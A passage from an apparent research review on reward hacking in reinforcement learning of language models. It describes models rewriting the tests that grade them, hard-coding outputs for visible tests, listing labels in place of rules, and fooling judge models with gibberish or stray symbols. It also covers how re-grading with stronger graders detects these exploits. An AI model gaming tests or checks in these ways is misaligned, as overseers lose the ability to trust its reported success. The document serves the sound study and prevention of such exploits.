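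The form of the exploit also suggests that it came from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to match an expression it could calculate.

Fine-tuning changes more than a model's tendency to cheat, so comparing fine-tuned models with models that weren't fine-tuned does not isolate the effect of the contaminated examples. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples each time, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. In all three small models they tested, exploitation began later with 5% than with the larger shares. In one Llama model, the exploitation rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares. In Qwen2.5-3B, it leveled off at about 19% of answers with the 5% share and at roughly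 half with the larger shares.

Some models were less susceptible than others, and Llama3.1-8B hardly ever exploited the test even after the original fine-tuning. A team can reduce the risk by filtering its fine-tuning data with a check of the true task, because a filter that uses the exploitable test keeps the cheating solutions that pass it.

### Why noisy rewards often do little harm

These results seem to conflict with studies in which models learned well from very inaccurate rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for up to 15% of groups in a programming task, and the best validation reward stayed within two points of a run with no reversed rewards.

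The main difference is that these experiments added errors at random. Reversing the rewards for a question makes its wrong answers more likely, but wrong answers to different questions usually have little in common. Rewarding correct answers to the other questions can still reinforce useful general methods. An exploit such as rewriting the test is the same on every problem, so every reward for it reinforces the same behavior.

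Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested this difference on arithmetic problems, using a grader that wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. A third error, which accepted answers with the chosen feature only half of the time, did not produce an exploit. The damage depended on the product of how much extra reward the feature earned and how often the untrained policy already produced it.

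Zhang's leaky tests fall between random noise and a general exploit. Their errors were systematic, because the same wrong program would pass every time. But the errors were concentrated in particular tasks, and a program that wrongly passed one task's tests was useless on another. On the task with the most wrong programs, the 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. Li and colleagues suggest that this lack of a shared error may explain why the tests did so little harm, but they have not tested the idea on a full-sized language model.

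Random errors can also be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in an experiment by Lv and colleagues when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. J was still 0.4, so under the simple theory the model should only have learned more slowly. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10% of individual rewards, rather than those of whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Runs with a fixed number of steps may also end before a weaker learning signal has had its full effect.

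The choice of model and test can make noisy rewards look more useful than they are. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### A wrong answer to one problem

The sail problem from the one-example experiment is hard to classify. Its stored answer is 12.8, but the exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, which rounds to 12.7. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the untrained model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its answers, about nine times as often as 12.8. After training, it gave 12.8 almost every time.

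If 12.7 is the only acceptable answer, this fits the definition of a grader exploit, because the share of correct final answers fell to almost zero as the training reward rose to nearly 100%. It also meets the stricter condition set by Skalse and colleagues, because the true reward on this problem fell as the proxy reward rose.

The policy also seems to have memorized the wrong value for this problem rather than learned a general habit of making errors. When Wang, Yang and colleagues corrected the stored answer to 12.7 and trained again, the best MATH-500 score was 73.4%, compared with 74.8% for the original answer. On AIME 2024, the scores were 17.9% and 17.5%, respectively. If training on 12.8 had taught the policy to round carelessly, its results on other problems would probably have been worse. Asking the trained policy for the cube roots of other numbers would be a more direct test.

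Learning 12.8 is therefore both memorization and a grader exploit, like the problem-specific exploits in the invented example. Whether it counts as an exploit also depends on the stronger grader. The value 12.8 is only 0.8% too high, so a stronger grader that allows errors of up to 1% would accept both answers, and learning 12.8 would then be only memorization.

The choice of label matters little for repairing the run, because correcting the stored answer removes the reward for 12.8 either way.

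### What exploitation predicts

If a general exploit causes the gap between training reward and true held-out accuracy, most of that gap should disappear when the training grader also scores the held-out problems. The difference between the training grader's score and a stronger grader's score on the same held-out answers, R(H, g) − R(H, s), should grow during training. In the run with padded explanations, R(H, g) ended at 0.940 and R(H, s) at 0.667.

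The growth can begin in the first epoch and does not depend on repeating problems. It should come from false positives, wrong answers that the grader accepts, and these should become more alike as the model comes to rely on one exploit. Problem-specific exploits such as the answer 12.8 are an exception, because they raise the training grader's score only on the training problems.

Training again with a better grader is a more direct test. The new run should have the same starting model, problems, settings and random seeds as the old one, as in Zhang's experiment. If an exploit caused held-out accuracy to fall, the better grader should prevent the fall. If the policy had memorized correct answers or fitted a narrow range of problems, the better grader would still reward those answers, and held-out accuracy should fall again.

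Comparing the two runs by their true held-out accuracy is important because a better grader lowers an inflated training reward even if the policy never learned an exploit. In Zhang's experiment, replacing the tests lowered training reward by 8.37 points but raised held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The gap shrank mainly because the reward became more accurate.

The better grader also has to supply most of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used an accurate grader on every tenth step, some runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but the worst collapses still happened. They had to use the accurate grader on every second step to prevent those collapses, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty grader rewarded.

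## Too little ability to learn the general solution

A policy that cannot solve its training problems may still earn reward on them by memorizing answers, fitting a narrow range of problems or exploiting the grader. Its lack of ability could be a cause of these three behaviors rather than a separate explanation for the gap.

### Storage and skill

Capacity can mean a model's room to store individual answers in its parameters, or its skill at finding the general method with the training given. More storage makes a gap possible because the model can memorize more training problems. Greater skill narrows the gap because the policy earns more of its reward by solving problems and less through shortcuts.

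Models rarely run short of storage in reinforcement learning. Even the smallest add-on that Thinking Machines trained had far more parameters than the number of bits of information the rewards could supply. A lack of storage would also make memorization harder and so reduce the gap, which means that only a lack of skill can plausibly explain a large one.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of skill. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three kinds of text in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. A newer model with 135 million parameters predicted encyclopedia articles slightly better than an older one with 405 million. Haque and colleagues argue that at this scale, success in reinforcement learning depends on a fluent starting model and an informative reward, not on parameter count. Their reward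 came from a learned model of text quality, so the result may not hold for problems with checkable answers.

### The argument for capacity as the underlying cause

The argument has five steps.

1. Training reinforces whichever rewarded answers the policy produces.
2. A policy with too little skill rarely produces a sound solution, so sound solutions earn it little reward.
3. The policy can still earn reward by lesser means, such as stored answers, a narrow method or an exploit.
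4. Training therefore reinforces the lesser means, and training reward rises more than held-out accuracy.
5. A more skilled policy would have learned the general solution from the same training, and its gap would be smaller.

In the simple policy from the previous section, training favors whichever accepted answer is already more common, so the policy's skill at the task can determine which one it learns. Suppose the policy gives the accepted wrong answer 2% of the time. If it gives the correct answer 20% of the time, training favors the correct answer. With the same grader and exploit, training favors the wrong answer if the policy gives the correct one only 0.5% of the time.

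The third and fifth steps are the most doubtful. A policy too weak to learn the general solution may also be unable to exploit the grader or memorize answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy cannot exploit a feature that fools the grader if it is too weak to produce that feature. A policy also cannot memorize an answer it never gives. A policy that can do none of these things earns little reward, so it has no large gap. The fifth step fails if more skilled policies are also better at finding exploits.

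### Learning efficiency from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The best evidence that small models learn less from the same training comes from the scaling study by Tan and colleagues, who trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 50,000 maths problems. They measured the error L, the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong. For a model with N billion parameters and an amount of training data D, they fitted

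log L = −k(N) log D + E(N)

where E(N) is a constant for each size and k(N) is the learning efficiency, which determines how quickly the error falls as training continues. Larger models have a higher k, but with diminishing returns:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the limit for very large models, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. A fit to the base models with up to 32 billion parameters gave K_max = 0.163 and N₀ = 17.0, and closely predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress. The table shows the effect of ten times as much training data, calculated from these values. The last column shows the accuracy the models actually reached.

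| Parameters | k(N) | Reduction in error from ten times the data | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 10% | 33.8% |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 22% | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 26% | 60.7% |

Far more data would hardly help the smallest model. This may be because it solves too few problems for most groups of rollouts to give it a training signal, rather than because it lacks the capacity for the general method.

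In an alternative model of the same runs, Tan and colleagues estimated how much of the error training could ever remove at each model size. The estimate was 0.07 for 3 billion parameters, 0.19 for 7 billion and 0.33 for 32 billion, but only 0.31 for 72 billion. These estimates come close to measuring a capacity limit directly, but they are extrapolated from the first 30% of each run.

The formula also fitted Llama 3 models, with different constants. They give a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a k of 0.074, slightly below the 0.080 of an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. A model's training before reinforcement learning can therefore matter as much as doubling its size.

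None of this shows that small models have larger gaps, because it concerns only held-out accuracy.

### Small models under different training

Some small models get worse under reinforcement learning. Researchers at Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 to write Q, a programming language that financial firms use (*Technical Report*, 2025). They fine-tuned each model on examples before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved every size except the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, whose pass rates typically fell. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained the most.

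A model of the same size did much better on another task. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan succeeded only if it met every constraint, such as the budget. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded. Fine-tuning on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model raised its success rate to 6.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to as much as 34.9%. Fine-tuning a model on successful examples before reinforcement learning may therefore remove an apparent capacity limit.

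The best reward also seemed to depend on model size. The two smaller models did best when the reward began with partial credit for each constraint and later required complete success. The 7-billion-parameter model did best with partial credit throughout. For the smallest model, switching rewards beat constant partial credit by only 1.8 points on 1,000 test tasks, which could be chance.

Wu and colleagues also tested the models on general-knowledge questions that require searching Wikipedia. The table shows the results with constant partial credit, in percent.

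| Parameters | Trips, before RL | Trips, after RL | Questions, before RL | Questions, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9 | 33.1 | 11.5 | 24.3 |
| 3 billion | 12.2 | 47.0 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| 7 billion | 19.7 | 62.8 | 41.9 | 36.7 |

The smallest model's score on the questions more than doubled, while the largest model's score fell. The largest model's score fell with three of the four rewards that Wu and colleagues tried. If a lack of skill caused narrow fit, the smallest model should have transferred worst. Tan and colleagues also found that training on maths reduced larger models' accuracy on logic puzzles, most clearly at 14 billion parameters. Larger models may have lost more because they had more ability to begin with.

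In the difficulty experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, however, the smaller model had the narrower fit. The case that lack of skill generally causes narrow fit is therefore weak.

### When honest reward is scarce

The link between skill and grader exploits has better support. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and deliberately let them rewrite the tests that determined their reward.

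Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but most attempts failed because their programs did not pass the new tests either. After about ten steps they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 steps they began to rewrite the tests so that they always passed, and this soon dominated training. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

Wu and Tang suspected that the exploit returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. They replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to the exploit. They also limited how many of the 256 rollouts in each step could contribute to the update as correct solutions. The lower they set this limit, from 50 down to 10, the sooner both models returned to the exploit.

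The limit on correct solutions changed how much reward was available without an exploit, but it didn't change the model or the problems. It is therefore strong evidence that training favors an exploit when correct solutions earn little reward.

However, the models had not reached the limit of their ability. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of unseen problems after training without access to the tests, but only 1.2% after training with access. It could have learned to solve more problems without the exploit, but the exploit earned reward faster. Qwen3-8B, a more capable model, also exploited the tests in 75.2% of its answers after the same training. Exploitation depends on how much reward the policy earns from solving problems compared with exploiting the tests, and the policy's skill is only one influence on that.

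Faulty tests can make it hard for any model to earn reward honestly. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, includes a few problems whose tests arbitrarily accept only one of several valid answers, which makes them nearly impossible to pass honestly. Models cheated much more often on these problems.

Harder tasks also lead to more exploits in models that have finished training. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks such as analyzing logs and speeding up programs. Each task had a standard version and a harder one with the same opportunities to cheat. A successful honest solution typically took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the harder one. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the harder version. The rate for OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same trend for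 most models on three puzzle games.

Across all 13 models in Thaman's standard tasks, however, the correlation between success and exploitation is slightly positive, at about 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest success rate, 76.1%, and used exploits in only 0.8% of runs, while o3 had the second-highest, 87.9%, and used them in 11.8%. Some successful runs used exploits, so the success rate does not measure only honest ability. Still, a model's training evidently affects its exploit rate in ways that its ability does not explain.

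### Hacking or inability in SpecBench

Evidence that weaker models hack more can depend on what counts as hacking. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and it could revise its program repeatedly. The visible tests check one feature at a time. Held-out tests check combinations of the same features, which the specification also requires. For a program c, the reward hacking gap is

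Δ(c) = visible-test score − held-out-test score

Nearly all agents got close to full marks on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the held-out ones and so had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that less capable models tend to hack more.

Inability alone could produce this pattern. If every agent scores about 100% on the visible tests, each agent's gap is the share of held-out tests its program fails. A less able programmer who honestly tried to meet the whole specification would also have a larger gap. The gap compares two graders on the same answers, so it measures grader error but does not show whether the agent had learned to exploit that error.

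Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that exploits were rare, which suggests that most failures were not deliberate. More often, the features worked individually but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the part that grouped rows could not use columns from the part that joined tables.

One clear exploit came from an agent that could partly solve the task. Asked for a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, it first wrote a genuine one that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a table of stored outputs for the visible tests, which scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because it had the higher visible score. As in the experiments by Wu and Tang, the shortcut scored better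 than the genuine solution the agent could manage.

Adding visible tests for combinations of features helps distinguish inability from a lack of feedback. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do the work once the visible tests covered it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combinations in those tasks were too difficult for the agents.

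The gap also tends to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, but size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). More importantly, the agents used the visible test scores to choose and revise programs, but the models' weights never changed. SpecBench therefore shows how a test suite can overrate a weak programmer's work, but it doesn't show how a gap develops during reinforcement learning.

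### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, reach the opposite conclusion about a different task, arguing that the shortcuts they found come from training and not from a failure of understanding. A model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some heading west, and has to find the rule that separates them. Suppose there are only two:

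- train0 has a red car and heads east.
- train1 has a blue car and heads west.

A good answer is "a train heads east if it has a red car". A model could instead write "train0 heads east, train1 heads west", which states no rule. The ordinary grader accepts both because it checks only whether an answer gives every train the right direction.

Helff and colleagues therefore rename the trains and cars and grade each answer again, without asking the model for a new one. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing, because the renamed problem has exactly the same structure. Here train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the red car, car0, becomes c1.

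| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train heads east if it has a red car | Accepted | Accepted |
| train0 heads east, train1 heads west | Accepted | Rejected |
| A train heads east if it has car0 | Accepted | Rejected |

The last answer looks like a rule but only identifies one train. An answer that passes with the original names but fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The test cannot detect a rule that happens to fit these trains but would fail on others, because such a rule passes with both sets of names.

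The next table shows results for the hardest 250 tasks. An answer counts as correct if it passed with the new names. OpenAI does not publish full details of its training, so for its models the second column shows what Helff and colleagues presume.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Correct | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Yes | 44% | 59 |
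| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | Yes | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 1% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |

Being unable to find the general rule is not enough to make a model use the shortcut. GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano were about equally bad at finding rules, but only GPT-5 nano listed labels. None of the models without RLVR used a shortcut on any task. RLVR was not enough either, since OLMo-3 7B was trained with it, solved none of these tasks, and still used no shortcuts.

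Smaller GPT-5 models used more shortcuts than larger ones, which fits the capacity argument. Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models list labels mainly when a rule is too hard to find. But more reasoning effort made GPT-5 mini both much better at finding rules and more likely to use shortcuts, so greater ability can help a model find shortcuts as well as rules.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary grader and one with the grader that renames the trains. For the copy trained with the ordinary grader, the two graders' scores began to diverge around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the copy trained with the renaming grader, the scores did not diverge.

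Both copies had the same size and starting skill, so the grader caused the difference. A capacity limit is therefore not a sufficient explanation, but it could still have contributed. The ordinary grader might have done less harm to a model that found rules easily. Testing that would require repeating both runs with models of several sizes.

SpecBench and the train experiment therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The SpecBench gap includes honest but incomplete work, which a better grader would reject without making the agent more capable. The train experiment measures a habit that developed under one grader but not the other.

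### What a capacity limit predicts

A size sweep trains several sizes from one model family on the same problems with the same grader. If too little ability causes the gap, the gap should shrink as the models get larger. The smaller models should reach a high training reward but a lower true held-out accuracy, R(H, s). If the small models have both low training reward and low held-out accuracy, they are underfitting, and the sweep does not support too little ability as the cause of a gap.

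If storage matters more, the gap should grow with model size, because larger models can memorize more. The gap could also rise and then fall. The smallest models might be too weak to find a shortcut, mid-sized models might find only the shortcut, and the largest might solve the problems without one. A sweep over two or three sizes could easily miss this pattern.

It is better to compare models of different sizes at the same training reward, and to subtract each model's starting gap. Comparing them after the same number of steps would be misleading, because larger models learn faster. A small model may have no gap at step 200 only because its training reward has hardly risen. The held-out problems should also be newer than the models, because larger models may remember more published answers.

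Even if the gap shrinks steadily as model size increases, that does not show what the small models used instead of the general solution. Identifying that still requires the separate scores R(T, g), R(T, s), R(H, s) and R(B, s) at each size.

Changing a model's size changes both how much it can store and how skilled it is, so a sweep over sizes should also vary skill at a fixed size. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on different numbers of worked solutions, none containing exploits, before reinforcement learning. If the copies fine-tuned on more solutions develop smaller gaps, the cause is a lack of skill that training can repair, and a larger model may be unnecessary.

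## Grading the same answers again with a stronger grader

If a policy has learned to exploit its grader, a better grader should give the same answers lower scores, and the difference should grow during training. Re-grading tests this directly because it changes only the grader.

### The procedure

Training programs save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, researchers sample answers to a random set of training problems, score each answer with the training grader g and a stronger grader s, and plot the two average scores, R(T, g) and R(T, s). If the curves rise together, the stronger grader also accepts the answers that earn the reward. If g's curve keeps rising while s's curve levels off or falls, a growing share of the reward goes to answers that s rejects.

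Both graders score the same answers, so a difference between their curves cannot come from problem difficulty, sampling settings or chance variation in the answers, any of which can explain a difference between training reward and benchmark accuracy.

Pairing also reduces noise. Let a be the share of answers that only g accepts and b the share that only s accepts. The difference between the scores is a − b, and for n answers to different problems its standard error is √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n). Suppose g accepts 70% of 1,000 answers and s accepts 60%, with a = 0.12 and b = 0.02. The standard error is then 1.1 points, compared with 2.1 points if each grader scored a separate set of 1,000 answers.

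The training log can't replace the stronger grader. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical runs with the same starting model and the same grader. In one run every accepted answer is right, and in the other some accepted answers are wrong. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so the logs of the two runs have the same probability distribution. Any test based on the log alone would therefore flag both runs equally often.

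The stronger grader should also be kept out of training, since a policy trained against it could learn to exploit it too. In experiments on safety questions about images, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to re-grade answers from hundreds of checkpoints but never to supply a reward. The study compared the share of exploits among all answers with their share among answers that earned more reward than the starting model's. If exploits are more common in the higher-reward group, they account for a disproportionate part of the reward gains.

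### Re-grading maths answers with GPT-4o

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used re-grading to compare several graders for maths. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the DeepScaleR dataset. A rule-based program compared each answer with the stored solution. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject some right ones, such as 45° when the stored solution is π/4. In most runs, a small judging model therefore checked every answer the rules rejected.

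Huang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters as one judge and fine-tuned it to make another, training it on about 20,000 of its own responses whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. They tested both judges on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected. Fine-tuning raised recall, the share of right answers that the judge accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62. It also raised precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, from 0.68 to 0.73.

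At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training problems. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score for about 450 steps and then rose sharply above it. GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run, and accuracy on the test problems collapsed. With the original judge, or with the rules alone, training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close throughout. Most of the exploits were single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long strings of gibberish.

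The same judge failed on two other training datasets. The maths scores in the table are averages over six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. The science scores come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training problems | Start of the divergence | Test score, rules only | Test score, with the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | about step 450 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
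| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | about step 400 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | about step 200 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

In the science run, the gap between training reward and GPT-4o's score reached about 0.2, and the final policy did slightly worse than the untrained model, which scored 36.4. The table probably understates the damage, because the best maths checkpoints may come from before it occurred. The original judge, which had done worse in the fixed test, raised the DeepScaleR average to 57.3.

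Memorizing right answers can't explain the late rise in training reward, because GPT-4o's score on the training problems would then have stayed high.

GPT-4o graded ordinary answers reliably. Two people checked 1,000 of its verdicts and agreed with it at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the checked answers came from models that had not trained against the judge, so the check is weak evidence of how accurately GPT-4o grades single symbols and gibberish. The fine-tuned judge had learned to agree with GPT-4o on ordinary answers, but the two disagreed widely once the policy produced unusual ones.

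Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a discriminative judge, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score, and accuracy on AIME 2024 ended at its highest level, 21.7%. They suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. This is plausible, but xVerify also had different training data, which could explain its resistance just as well. Its larger size is a less likely reason, because a version with 0.5 billion parameters also resisted nearly all the trick answers they tried.

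### A panel of judges for rubrics

Re-grading is harder when a question has no single correct answer. In the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to held-out questions. The study could therefore detect exploits that work on new questions, but it could not detect exploits tied to particular training questions.

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was an exploit. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training grader now accepted but had not accepted at the previous checkpoint. They counted such a new credit as incorrect if all three panel judges rejected it. Each criterion has a weight in the rubric, and

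exploitation rate = weight of the incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

Suppose an answer gains credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three judges on the panel reject only the last criterion, the exploitation rate is 20%. If two of them also reject the first, the rate stays at 20%, because the formula counts only unanimous rejections, which makes the rate a cautious estimate.

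When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The higher starting rate in science fits GPT-4o-mini's lower accuracy there. When it graded the untrained model's answers, it accepted 19.8% of all criteria in science and 10.3% in medicine that the panel's majority judged unmet. With a more accurate training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

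The exploitation rate can rise merely because real improvement has slowed, even if the policy produces no more exploits than before. Suppose 64 of 164 equally weighted new credits are incorrect, a rate of 39%. If the policy later gains another 64 incorrect credits in the same number of steps but only 34 correct ones, the rate is 65%. The panel's score fell late in these runs, which is stronger evidence of harm. The medical policy's score on the outside benchmark HealthBench also peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

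The medical result was similar for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger ones higher scores, but in all three the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the rise at these sizes.

The 53,447 incorrect credits fell into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the training grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer had not stated. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but they fell into the three groups in nearly the same proportions. A more accurate model may therefore have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

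The panel's members also agreed with medical experts slightly more than GPT-4o-mini did. On a scale from 0 to 100 (macro-F1), they scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel is therefore probably wrong in some of the cases where it disagrees with GPT-4o-mini.

### A warning sign without a second grader

Three leading models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no second grader. They gave the policy each question together with its rubric and sampled ten answers. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average of

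(log-probability per token without the rubric) − (log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. A gap near zero means the policy answers much the same way with or without the rubric. Training should move the gap towards zero as the policy learns what good answers contain.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the gap moved towards zero until the middle of the run and then stalled or reversed. With the stronger training grader, the gap kept closing until the end. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Across the three sizes of medical policy, the checkpoint with the best gap had a panel score within 0.13% of the highest. Choosing the checkpoint by GPT-4o-mini's score gave a panel score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the highest, which is still a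 small loss.

The measure depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the panel, whose scores for those answers stayed high and stable throughout both runs with GPT-4o-mini. Without this check, they couldn't rule out that a closing gap was caused by worse answers written with the rubric. The proof by Moya and colleagues also applies to this measure. The gap is calculated without information about which answers are right, so it can't reliably detect exploits in every possible run, however well it worked in these.

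### Accurate grading of a poor rubric

The self-internalization gap also can't be used to detect a faulty rubric, because it improves as the policy absorbs the rubric, even a poor one. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving and the panel's score agreed with the training reward. Yet when the same three models rated the answers without the rubric, they found that quality had fallen.

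On these 1-to-7 ratings, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the presence criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the criteria that checked for truth or absence.

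A better training grader still reduced the loss of overall quality. Across all the runs, the loss in medicine was 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it was 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini. To find the remaining loss, the stronger grader has to judge the answers by a different standard as well as more accurately.

### Correcting for the stronger grader's errors

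The stronger grader makes mistakes of its own, and if their rates are known, a simple formula can correct its score. Let p be the true share of right answers and q the share that the stronger grader accepts. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of right answers that it accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so

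q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the stronger grader accepts 60% of answers, with a TPR of 0.92 and an FPR of 0.05, then p = (0.60 − 0.05)/(0.92 − 0.05), or about 0.63, so the raw score was about three points too low. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction requires a grader that does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, because the denominator is zero when TPR equals FPR.

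Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error in the raw score depends on the policy's accuracy. The score tends to be too high for a weak policy, which gives many wrong answers that the grader could accept by mistake, and too low for a strong policy, which gives many right answers that the grader could reject. With the error rates above, the error changes direction at a true accuracy of 38%.

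An imperfect stronger grader can make a run without reward exploitation look as if it has some. Suppose the training grader is perfect and the policy improves from 40% to 80% correct. The stronger grader's score rises only from 39.8% to 74.6%, so the difference between the two graders' scores grows from 0.2 to 5.4 points, although the policy has learned no exploit. Correcting the stronger grader's score for its errors removes this gap.

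The correction also adds uncertainty, because people have to estimate TPR and FPR by grading some answers by hand. In the formula by Lee and colleagues, the uncertainty depends on the number of re-graded answers and the number of hand-graded ones. With 1,000 re-graded answers, plus 100 right and 100 wrong answers graded by hand, the corrected 63% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, which is larger than the three-point correction. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small hand-graded sample, then adding more of whichever kind of answer, right or wrong, contributes more uncertainty.

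### Error rates that change during training

The correction works only if TPR and FPR describe the answers the grader is scoring now. Training changes those answers and favors the ones the training grader wrongly accepts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured how fast this can happen by training models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. One faulty grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, because nearly all the remaining wrong answers were close. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the policy had little left to learn from, and its true accuracy leveled off below that of a policy trained with an exact grader.

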